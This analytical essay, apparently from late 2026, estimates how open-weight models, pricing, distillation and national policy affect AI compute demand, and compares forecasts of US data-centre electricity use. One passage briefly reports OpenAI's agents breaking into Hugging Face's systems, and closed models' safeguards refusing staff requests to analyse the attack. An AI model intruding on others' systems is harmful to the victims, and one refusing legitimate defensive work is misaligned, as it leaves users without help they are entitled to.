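Running a large model takes a minimum amount of hardware, however few people use it, because all the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, though it uses only about 37 billion for any one piece of text. At one byte each, the weights fill 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. A company that wants to run V3 privately on such servers therefore needs two, with a combined power rating of about 20 kilowatts.

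Those two servers could serve many people at once, because chips handle requests in batches. Suppose a private user keeps its servers 10 percent busy while a large provider keeps its servers 60 percent busy. The private user then needs six times as many chips for each answer. The difference in electricity is smaller, since an idle server draws less than a busy one, but the building must still have the power available. Closed models reduce demand in this respect, because one developer can pool all its customers on the same machines.

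However, few users of open weights have to run them privately. Any company with servers may offer an open-weight model to customers, and Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks all do, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A host that leaves its chips idle has higher costs and will struggle to match its competitors' prices. Splitting a model's users among several hosts still loses some of the benefit of pooling, but probably much less than running the model on private servers does.

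Small open models can run on home computers, where they use no data-centre capacity. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. The net effect on demand depends on where people run open-weight models, and nobody reliably tracks that.

### Prices and use

Open models are often much cheaper to use than closed ones because hosts compete to sell the same weights. ChinaTechNews's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) relayed a July price comparison in which about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At those prices, the same budget bought 57 times as much text from DeepSeek as from Anthropic.

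American companies first responded to their AI bills by capping what staff could spend, then by moving work to cheaper models. When Cursor priced building a web browser from scratch, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for everything cost a little over $10,000, while splitting the work between Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. Some customers would never start the project at the higher price.

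The amount of computing that the lower price adds is harder to estimate. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token, the unit of text that models read and write, had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023 while spending on language models rose. This implies that people now buy more than ten times as many tokens. Models also became far more useful in that time, so the lower price can't explain all of the increase.

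A short sale gives clearer evidence of how price affects use. OpenAI discounted two models, Terra and Luna, between 27 July and 14 August 2026. On OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many models, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol, a third OpenAI model still at its list price, rose about 10 percent. But OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* also found that OpenAI had taken most of its extra share from other model developers. Much of the response to a price cut therefore comes from customers switching models. The discount also lasted under three weeks, so some customers may have used it to do work they would otherwise have done later.

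Cheap tokens often take less computing to produce. If an open-weight model needs a third as much computing per token as a closed one, switching to it adds to demand only when users consume more than three times as many tokens. I expect many would, particularly those who run software agents all day, but I can't confirm this from the sale data.

Companies that sell computing evidently expect open weights to be good for business. Microsoft rents out the machines that many open-weight models run on. In August it published an industry letter arguing that open weights create competition among cloud providers, chip makers and applications as well as model developers, and so lower costs (Microsoft, 2026).

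### Who pays for the next model

Revenue from closed models pays for more chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent a little over 50 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. At most about 14 cents went to serving paying customers, up to 4 cents to free use of Claude, and about 34 cents to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. When a customer pays a competitive host for an open-weight model, most of the dollar covers running the model, and the model's developer may receive nothing. A dollar spent on a closed model therefore adds more to research compute and less to inference than a dollar spent on an open one.

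Open-weight developers have trouble filling that gap with investors' money. According to Hedlin (2026), *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, some have reported that they struggle to raise capital because investors view a business less favorably when it gives away its main product.

Closed developers got money from investors as well as customers. Grogan argues that cloud companies financed the boom by investing in developers that then spent the money on the same companies' clouds. Amazon, for example, had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon its main cloud and training partner. Grogan concludes that this circular funding inflated both valuations and compute spending, and that the era of such companies is over. The circular funding is real, but the conclusion, from March 2026, has held up poorly, since Anthropic's sales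 outgrew its compute bill within months. Investors also had a reason to expect those sales, because nobody else could sell the model.

A company can pay for a large fleet of chips without closed models. Meta financed its open-weight Llama models with advertising revenue, and Nvidia earns money on its chips whichever model they run. Revenue from closed models is the main way for a developer without another business to keep up with that spending, which describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than it describes Google or Meta.

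### Distillation and the short lead

Closed weights protect a developer's revenue only until a cheaper model can do the same work. Some competitors shorten that time through distillation, which closed weights can't prevent. They train their own models on a leading model's answers, often to programming or reasoning tasks. They still have to pre-train a base model, but the answers replace much of the experimentation and data creation that the leading developer paid for.

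Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones. They also tolerate outsiders using distillation for less advanced systems, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, but their terms of use forbid using it to replicate a leading model without permission. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to help them detect unauthorised distillation.

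The accusations against Chinese developers vary in strength. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said in July 2026 that Moonshot "may have" run a covert platform for large-scale distillation of American models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In a stronger account, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, writes that Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Even if it did, nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation.

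Distillation cuts research compute in one way, by letting the follower skip experiments that the leader has already done. The five developers in the example would get a similar saving by pooling their results, but here the leader hasn't agreed to share. Distillation probably affects the leader more, because it leaves the leader less time to earn back its spending before it needs a better model.

How much time it has depends on how far open-weight models lag. Epoch AI measures the lag as the time since closed models first reached a similar score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and by the end of Kimi K2.6's release week the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was at 159.4. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the lag for a single model is rough. The lag averaged four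 months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026.

The table adds figures for October 2025, September 2026 (photographs) and October 2026 from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It also includes a July figure from Britain's AI Security Institute and a task-length figure that Mozilla calculated from the data of METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks that AI can complete.

| Date | What the tests cover | Lag of open-weight models |
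|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of task completed | about 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

These readings don't show a steady trend, since the tests differ. The AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months for cyber tasks in 2025, so the gap narrowed on that measure. Mozilla found a gap of five points on Epoch AI's index on 1 September 2026, down from the spring average of eight, but noted that the gap resets with every round of releases. A buyer cares more about whether a model can do the job, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding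 and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

Epoch AI infers from the short lead that a company can't hold its market with a model of fixed ability and has to keep developing better ones or offer better services around them. That raises spending. A short lead could also lower spending if investors decide that rivals will collect the reward, and the US government seems to worry about this. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the government to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, to protect investment in American frontier models. So far the upward pressure on spending has been stronger, since investment kept climbing through 2026 while the lead stayed at a few months.

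The pressure on leading labs comes from followers releasing open models, not from the leaders keeping theirs closed. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, competitors could sell that model the same day, and OpenAI would be in the same race with less money.

### What American companies use

On 20 November 2026 two House committees, on homeland security and on China, published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It covered three companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Airbnb had put Alibaba's models into its customer support, DoorDash had authorised several Chinese model families, and Anysphere had built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's.

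The committees reported that 60 percent of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren 2026). They warned that such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models because it leaves out companies that run them on their own servers. It can also overstate their use, because it leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and developers who choose a service with many models are probably keener than most to find a cheap one. The data is better evidence of the trend than of the level. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models had 1.2 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in peak periods of 2025, and that Chinese developers had over 45 percent by April 2026.

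If open-weight models need less computing per token than closed models, they account for 60 percent of tokens but less than 60 percent of the chips in use.

The committees also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The ratio depends on the models compared. It was over 50 for Fable and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July, and just over 3 for Fable and Kimi K3. A cheaper model may also need more tokens or more attempts to finish the same task. The committees didn't estimate what a company would pay to run a model on its own servers, where low utilisation would raise the cost.

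Open models also attracted companies for reasons other than price. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" to adapt them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. When Hugging Face's staff asked the leading closed models for help analysing the attack, safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

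The trend could still reverse. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had bought Cursor in August, so Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch.

The committees' 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and a national programme for American open-weight models. The programme would offer public compute and lawful access to American frontier models for training. That access would amount to licensed distillation. Uren supports the programme and says that current American open-weight models are not as good as the Chinese ones. He expects fierce opposition from OpenAI and Anthropic.

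### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute has proposed a bargain that might persuade closed developers to publish weights voluntarily. The developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which can punish competitors for acting together, so they can cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a developer that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies could then plan products around American releases, which now come irregularly and at the developer's discretion.

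The proposal's sponsors admit that the released models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and harmless to the developers' intellectual property. They believe such models exist but the range is narrow. If Chinese open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about four months, then to beat them an American release has to match a closed model less than four months old, which its developer is still selling at full price. In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, below the 145.8 of an open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba had just released.

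Safety is a second obstacle, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. The bargain relies on independent evaluators to catch dangerous models before release, and it isn't clear who they would be. The federal government's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

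The developers might also reject the bargain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange information about distillation without special protection, so a legal guarantee may be worth less to them than the sales they would lose. Hedlin suggests paying for openness instead. The government would commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to American developers whose open-weight models met set standards, and closed developers could sell the right to distil their models.

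None of these plans is likely to reduce demand for compute. The antitrust protection would cover only cooperation on security, so developers would keep repeating one another's experiments. Regular American releases would give companies more cheap models to use. The committees' public compute and Hedlin's payments would support more training.

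## How much electricity does frontier AI need, for one model and for the country?

The power a training run needs depends on how much computing it takes, how long it lasts, how efficient the chips are and how much extra power the data centre uses. Outsiders can estimate these fairly well for a single run, but they know far less about how heavily chips are used across the US. This is one reason forecasts of the country's data centre electricity use in 2030 range from about 380 TWh to more than 840 TWh.

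### One training run

The calculation has two steps:

- chips needed = compute ÷ (run length × utilisation × chip speed)
- site power = chips needed × server power per chip × PUE

Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 100,000 H100s for 145 days at 40 percent of peak speed. Those chips would need a 153-megawatt site, at 1.275 kilowatts of server power per chip and a PUE of 1.2. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote for the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute, gives a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts for the Memphis site where xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4. The match supports the overhead figures but doesn't confirm the run length or utilisation, which are illustrative.

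The table shows how the power changes when one assumption changes and the compute stays the same.

| Chips | Run length | Utilisation | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 145 days | 40% | 153 MW |
| H100 | 100 days | 40% | 221 MW |
| H100 | 145 days | 20% | 305 MW |
| Blackwell racks | 145 days | 40% | 80 MW |

A developer that wants its model sooner needs a bigger site, even though the total energy hardly changes. Lower utilisation also requires a bigger site. Developers now do more reinforcement learning, for which Denain and Wu assumed chips reach at most 20 percent of peak speed. Chips waiting for data draw less than their rated power, but the site must still be able to supply peak power.

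A single run is hard to supply because it needs so much power in one place at one time, but its total energy use is modest by comparison. At full load for 145 days, the 153-megawatt site would use 0.53 TWh. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70 percent of their rated power on average, which would lower the total to about 0.37 TWh. That is as much electricity as Seattle uses in 15 days, and about 0.2 percent of what American data centres used in 2024.

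### The forecast for 2030

Training compute has been growing 4- to 5-fold a year, but power has grown more slowly because chips have become more efficient and training runs have become longer. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI published a formula that divides growth in compute by growth in run length and growth in chip efficiency to get growth in power. If compute grows 4-fold in a year, runs lengthen by 26 percent and chips do 40 percent more work per watt, power grows by 4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.3-fold. Power at actual sites has grown at nearly the same rate, about 2.2-fold a year since 2018. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts, and two years later Grok 3 needed about seven times as much.

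For the years to 2030, EPRI and Epoch AI changed two of the inputs.

| Growth per year | Past | Lower forecast | Higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4.0x | 4.2x | 4.2x |
| Run length | 1.26x | 1.20x | 1.10x |
| Chip efficiency | 1.40x | 1.52x | 1.33x |
| Power | 2.3x | 2.3x | 2.9x |

EPRI and Epoch AI expected run length to grow more slowly because many runs already last more than 100 days and competitors release new models every few months. Even without competitors, a run longer than 14 or 15 months would make little sense, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. The higher efficiency figure assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which could double the work a chip does per watt. They also varied the annual growth in compute between 3.6 and 4.9 times and drew many random combinations of the inputs. Their middle estimate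 was that power demand would grow 2.6 times a year, with most results between 2.2 and 2.9.

The forecast that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW extends the trend for the largest runs, which stood at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth at 2.2 times a year gives 4.1 GW, and growth at 2.9 times a year gives 16.4 GW. Grok 3's site was already at 150 MW, and starting from there would give 8 to 31 GW.

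The three growth rates also affect one another. If chips improve faster than expected, developers may do more computing instead of using less power. If runs stop getting longer, developers may accept slower growth in compute instead of building bigger sites, which would make the high end of the range too high. Growth may also be uneven, since GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. EPRI reports that the power capacity of the largest AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.95 a year, a little below the forecast's lower limit.

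Cost is probably the strongest reason to doubt the upper half of the range. The Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion, and EPRI and Epoch AI say a single cluster would cost hundreds of billions by 2030 if growth continued at this pace. They didn't model whether anyone could supply the electricity, and Epoch AI says it isn't certain that so much growth is feasible by 2030.

### Anthropic's projections

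Anthropic expected larger runs sooner. Its *Build AI in America* (July 2025) projected that a single training run would use a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of American companies needing similar capacity, it put the total for frontier training at 20 to 25 GW by 2028, and it expected the whole American AI industry to need at least 50 GW by then. Anthropic was arguing for faster permits and grid connections, so it had a reason to choose high numbers. However, its forecast for 5 GW runs was a year later than the one it made in March 2025, which had them arriving by 2027.

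The 50 GW figure is based on forecasts from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and RAND, a think tank. SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would need about 80 GW of computing load worldwide by 2028, including 56 GW in the United States. RAND projected 117 GW worldwide. The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data-centre electricity use, and half of 80 to 117 GW is 40 to 58 GW.

EPRI and Epoch AI's growth rates give 0.9 to 2 GW for the largest training run at the start of 2028 and 1.9 to 5.7 GW a year later. Anthropic's two figures are near the top of that range, but they exceed what developers had scheduled for individual sites. None of the American sites on the list of large sites that EPRI and Epoch AI compiled in August 2025 had a firm date for reaching 2 GW before 2030. OpenAI's Abilene campus was to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, and Meta's Louisiana campus 1.5 GW by the end of 2027.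 Amazon planned to expand its Indiana campus for Anthropic to 2.2 GW, with no date.

The first phase of the Indiana campus had 400,000 chips and 0.45 GW of power. At the same power per chip, the roughly 700,000 chips it held by the end of 2025 imply about 0.8 GW. That is several times what the trend required for a single training run at that date, so site size wasn't limiting the size of runs. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) found that 52 of the 100 largest American projects came from companies that had never built a data centre. Those 52 projects total 87 GW, an average of 1.7 GW each, and nobody knows how many will be finished.

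Developers' fleet sizes give another check. GPT-4.5 used perhaps 65,000 chips, about a third of OpenAI's mid-2024 fleet and about a sixth of its fleet at the end of that year. Forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If developers still commit between a sixth and a third of their chips to the largest run, that would support a run of 0.8 to 2 GW. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027, if it means 12 GW, would support a run of 2 to 4 GW. A 2 GW run around the end of 2027 is therefore plausible.

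The total of 20 to 25 GW for 2028 is much less likely. If frontier developers put the same shares of their chips into one run, they would need to own 60 to 150 GW, while BloombergNEF expects all American data centres to reach 118 GW in 2030. Anthropic's number fits its 50 GW total only if each developer puts about half of its chips into one run.

Developers can split a large training run across several sites. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas, and it has reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart. Splitting a run reduces the load on each local grid, but developers must pay for long fibre links and lose some efficiency to delays between sites.

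### One national project

A government could get a larger run sooner by pooling the country's chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national project, with spending on the scale of the Apollo programme and private companies' chips added, could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 400 times the compute of Grok 4. It estimated that the run would need about 7.4 GW, less than the top of its range for an ordinary company's run in 2030.

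The 7.4 GW figure assumes chips more efficient than Blackwell. Performing 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation would take 58 million H100-equivalents. That much capacity in Blackwell racks would have a computing load of about 39 GW. Switching to 8-bit numbers could halve the load, but reaching 7.4 GW would still require chips about 2.6 times as efficient as Blackwell. A longer run would also reduce the power needed.

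Getting enough chips would also be difficult. The five frontier labs used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If their stock tripled every year, the labs would have about 55 million by the end of 2027, and the project would need nearly all of those chips for more than three months. As of late 2026, the government hasn't proposed a project like this.

### The country's AI capacity

EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 5 GW of AI capacity in August 2025, half of the world's 10 GW. They projected US capacity in 2030 in several ways. Extending the growth of installed Nvidia chips gives 60 GW, and assuming an aggressive expansion of chip production gives 70 GW. If hyperscalers' investment keeps growing by 40 percent a year, capacity would reach 50 GW, but if it grows by only 5 percent a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, capacity would reach 30 GW.

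The 5 GW starting point was probably too low. At the 60 to 70 percent annual growth behind the two highest projections, it would reach about 10 GW by the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone were expected to have 10 to 12 GW by then. Some of that capacity is abroad, but Google, Meta, xAI and the cloud companies also have large amounts of capacity in the United States. EPRI and Epoch AI assumed that half of the world's AI capacity was American, although a dataset of large AI clusters that they cite put the American share at 75 percent.

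### Berkeley Lab's model

The most detailed forecast of electricity use comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. The reference case for 2030 is 649 TWh, and the full range is 521 to 843 TWh. These figures exclude cryptocurrency mining.

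The estimate starts with market researchers' figures for shipments of servers and AI chips, and assumes that an AI server lasts five years to calculate how many were running each year. There were 4.2 million servers with AI chips in 2024, and the number of AI servers rises to nearly 19 million in 2030. The number of servers is multiplied by the average power each one draws, and the power used by storage and networks is added. The total is then multiplied by the PUE for the type of building, which is the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment.

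The average power is the least certain step. Smith and colleagues treat a server as alternating between working and idling:

average power = working power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

They assumed that a training server works 80 percent of the time, that an inference server will work 20 percent of the time by 2030, and that an idle server draws 20 percent of its rated power. If, for illustration, a working server draws 80 percent of its rating, a 10.2-kilowatt H100 server would average 6.9 kilowatts in training and 3.3 kilowatts in inference. If the inference server worked 30 percent of the time and idled at 30 percent of its rating, it would average 4.6 kilowatts, about 40 percent more with no new hardware.

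Smith and colleagues had no measurements of how busy inference servers are. They had assumed 40 percent utilization in their previous report, from December 2024, but lowered the figure after industry experts told them that companies buy enough servers for the busiest hour and leave many idle at other times. Some experts thought commercial servers could draw as much as half their rated power when idle, while a hardware architect at a chip company supported 20 percent.

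| Change from the reference case | Electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom chips, such as Google's TPUs | 664 TWh |
| AI servers last four years | 590 TWh |
| Inference servers busier, with higher idle power | 782 TWh |
| All low values together | 521 TWh |
| All high values together | 843 TWh |

The busier-inference case changes the total more than any other assumption. Smith and colleagues didn't model shortages of grid power, new regulations or technical breakthroughs, so the uncertainty is wider than the range of 521 to 843 TWh.

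### From 649 TWh to 148 GW

Using 649 TWh in a year means drawing 74 GW on average. Smith and colleagues assumed that data centres use half of the grid capacity they request, because operators keep spare equipment and allow for maintenance, so a 74 GW draw corresponds to 148 GW of requested capacity. The same method gives 44 GW for 2024, so the country would have to add about 17 GW of connections a year.

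The capacity estimate depends as much on the assumed 50 percent utilisation as on the forecast of electricity use. At 60 percent utilisation the requirement would be 123 GW, and at 70 percent it would be 106 GW. In the busier-inference case, 148 GW would supply 782 TWh at 60 percent utilisation. The 148 GW also doesn't equal the generating capacity the country needs to build, since utilities don't build a gigawatt of generation for every gigawatt a customer requests, and some data centres will generate their own power.

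In the reference case, data centres use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of American electricity. That share is based on a total of about 5,500 TWh from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the grid. The total looks high, because the country used 4,216 TWh in 2025 and growth of 2 percent a year would bring that to only about 4,650 TWh in 2030. Data centres would then use 14 percent.

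### Why the forecasts differ

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, February 2026) based its forecast on construction projects. It sorted the projects in each state by whether they were under construction, in advanced planning or in early planning, then varied how many would go ahead. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, works from equipment shipments, much as Berkeley Lab does. Its *Energy demand from AI* projected that American data centres would use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, a rise of 130 percent, which implies a total of about 425 TWh. S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* and Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) also give forecasts.

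| Forecaster | Published | Figure for 2030 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | 649 TWh (521 to 843) | Electricity use, without crypto mining |
| Blanford and colleagues | February 2026 | about 380 to 790 TWh | Electricity use, with crypto mining |
| S&P Global Energy | 2026 edition | 728 TWh | Electricity use, up from 366 TWh in 2025 |
| IEA | early 2025 | about 425 TWh | Electricity use |
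| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | 118 GW | Installed capacity |
| Rhodium Group | April 2026 | 10% (14% in a high case) | Share of national power generation |

Some of these gaps disappear once the units match. BloombergNEF's 118 GW isn't directly comparable with Berkeley Lab's 148 GW, which is requested grid capacity. If 118 GW of data centres averaged 63 percent of capacity, they would use about 651 TWh, close to Berkeley Lab's total. Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF puts data centres at about 12 percent of American electricity in 2030, which is close to Berkeley Lab's share. Blanford and colleagues' capacity estimate of 56 to 132 GW covers only the computing equipment and leaves out cooling.

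S&P Global Energy and Berkeley Lab agree more closely about data centres' electricity use in 2030 than in 2025. Smith and colleagues' growth rate implies about 234 TWh for 2025, while S&P's figure is 366 TWh. S&P therefore expects use to double in five years, and Berkeley Lab expects it to almost triple. Cryptocurrency mines may explain part of the 2025 difference, since S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) includes them in its estimate that the grid supplied data centres with 64.4 GW that year.

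Smith and colleagues attribute the IEA's lower number to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies will buy. The IEA has since updated its world forecast, which remains close to the earlier one. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that data centres worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, with supply chain shortages slowing growth in the near term. If American data centres used 649 TWh of that, 301 TWh would be left for the rest of the world. The IEA's 2025 forecast had electricity use by China's data centres growing by about 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030, which would leave very little for China's existing use, Europe and everyone else. So either the IEA's world total is too low or Berkeley Lab's American total is too high.

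### What the 2026 figures suggest

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, forecasts total electricity use one or two years ahead in its Short-Term Energy Outlook. In November 2026 it expected use to rise from 4,216 TWh in 2025 to 4,306 TWh in 2026 and 4,370 TWh in 2027 (CNA, 2026). The EIA counts most data centres as commercial users, along with shops and offices. Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido de consumo* (2026) gives commercial sales of 1,503 TWh in 2025, 1,557 TWh in 2026 and 1,600 TWh in 2027.

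These totals are hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's reference case.

| Increase over the previous year | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All electricity use (EIA) | 90 TWh | 64 TWh |
| Commercial sales (EIA) | 54 TWh | 43 TWh |
| Data centres (Berkeley Lab's growth rates) | 68 TWh | about 72 TWh |

The 2027 value for data centres is based on steady growth between Berkeley Lab's figures for 2026 and 2028. For both forecasts to be right, sales to shops, offices and other commercial customers would have to fall in both years, and total electricity use in the rest of the country would have to fall in 2027. Power that data centres generate for themselves may not appear in the sales figures, which could explain part of the gap. But the EIA already had most of the year's data when it made its 2026 forecast, while Smith and colleagues used equipment forecasts from December 2025, so the likelier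 explanation is that data centres grew more slowly in 2026 than in the reference case.

The difference for 2027 has another cause. Infobae reported that in August 2026 the EIA cut its forecast for growth in Texas's electricity load in 2027 from 14 percent to 6 percent, after the state's governor announced a halt to new data-centre development. Equipment forecasts made in 2025 could not have included the halt.

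### How the forecasts have changed

BloombergNEF's forecast has risen the most. In December 2025, BloombergNEF raised its 2035 forecast for American data centres by 36 percent, to 106 GW, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025). That implies an April 2025 forecast of about 78 GW. In July 2026 BloombergNEF raised it again, to 194 GW, about 2.5 times the April 2025 figure. Both increases came mainly from a longer list of announced projects, which grew by 101 GW between December and July.

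Forecasts based on announced projects rise when developers announce more, whether or not they can build them. BloombergNEF therefore expects only some of these projects to be built. It also made an upper estimate from forecasts of chip sales, and that estimate implies 63 GW more American capacity by 2033 than it expects companies to build. BloombergNEF attributes the gap to limits on energy.

EPRI has also raised its forecast, by about 60 percent since 2024, because of record development over 18 months. Blanford and colleagues say announced capacity should be treated as an indicator of the pipeline, not a forecast of near-term peak demand.

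Berkeley Lab's new reference case puts electricity use in 2028 at 464 TWh, in the middle of its earlier range of 6.7 to 12 percent of American electricity. Its estimates for 2023 and 2024 are lower than before because companies had received fewer AI chips than the lab first thought and because of its new assumptions about inference. Market researchers have also cut their forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, but they have raised their forecasts of chip revenue because buyers are ordering fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. The number of chips alone would therefore give the wrong trend for electricity use.

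Skeptics have used chip supply to argue that the forecasts are too high. London Economics International, a consultancy working for the Southern Environmental Law Center, calculated in July 2025 that meeting the projections for American data centres in 2030 would take 90 percent of the world's chip supply, which it called unrealistic, according to Utility Dive. The law center opposes many new gas plants, so it had an interest in a low forecast. Chip makers have since expanded their plans, and BloombergNEF's chip-based estimate puts 64 percent of the new capacity in the United States. The chip-supply objection still holds against the sum of utilities' forecasts, which can count the same project several times.

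### How much belongs to the closed frontier developers

Nobody publishes the frontier developers' electricity use, but their capacity allows a rough estimate. The one below covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and leaves out Meta because it releases both open and closed models. It uses these assumptions:

- OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing load at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.4 GW.
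- Google DeepMind's and xAI's chips need 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about the ratio for OpenAI, which gives 1.7 GW and 0.7 GW.
- The sites have a PUE of 1.15, close to Berkeley Lab's value for AI facilities.
- Ninety percent of the capacity is in the United States.
- Average draw is between 40 and 70 percent of capacity. The upper value is EPRI's figure for AI servers, and the lower one allows for idle inference servers.
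- American data centres were using electricity at a rate of 266 TWh a year at the end of 2025 and 336 TWh a year at the end of 2026, from Berkeley Lab's growth rates.

Adjusting for PUE and location raises the four developers' power capacity at the end of 2025 from 5.7 GW to 5.9 GW. At 70 percent average draw, that is 4.1 GW, or 36 TWh a year.

| | Computing load | Electricity at that rate | Share of US data centres |
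|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2025 | 3.3 GW | 12 to 21 TWh a year | 5 to 8% |
| All four developers, end of 2025 | 5.7 GW | 21 to 36 TWh a year | 8 to 14% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | 11 GW | 40 to 70 TWh a year | 12 to 21% |
| All four developers, end of 2026, if Google DeepMind and xAI doubled | 16 GW | 57 to 100 TWh a year | 17 to 30% |

Adding Meta's AI lab would raise the 2025 share to between 9 and 16 percent. The 2026 rows are less reliable, because the 11 GW is the middle of an outside forecast and the doubling for Google DeepMind and xAI is a guess. The shares would be higher if data centres as a whole grew more slowly in 2026 than Berkeley Lab expected, and lower if calculated from S&P's larger national total.

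Even at the top of the range, the closed frontier developers used less than a third of US data centre electricity and at most about 2 percent of all US electricity. Their share of the growth is larger, since by these estimates the four developers add 37 to 64 TWh a year between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, while all data centres add 70. The upper end would leave almost no growth for the rest of the industry, which is implausible, so either the developers' average draw is nearer 40 percent or the national estimate is too low.

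The frontier developers' share of data-centre electricity could be much larger by 2030. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55 percent of data-centre electricity in their reference case, or about 62 percent with cooling included. That is the upper limit for the frontier developers, who would reach it only if they used every AI server in the country.

### Training compared with inference

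Berkeley Lab attributed to training about 35 percent of the power drawn by AI servers in 2024 and expected that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2030. Frontier developers seem to devote a much larger share to training and experiments. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that AI power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, and Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that most of its compute budget went to work other than serving customers.

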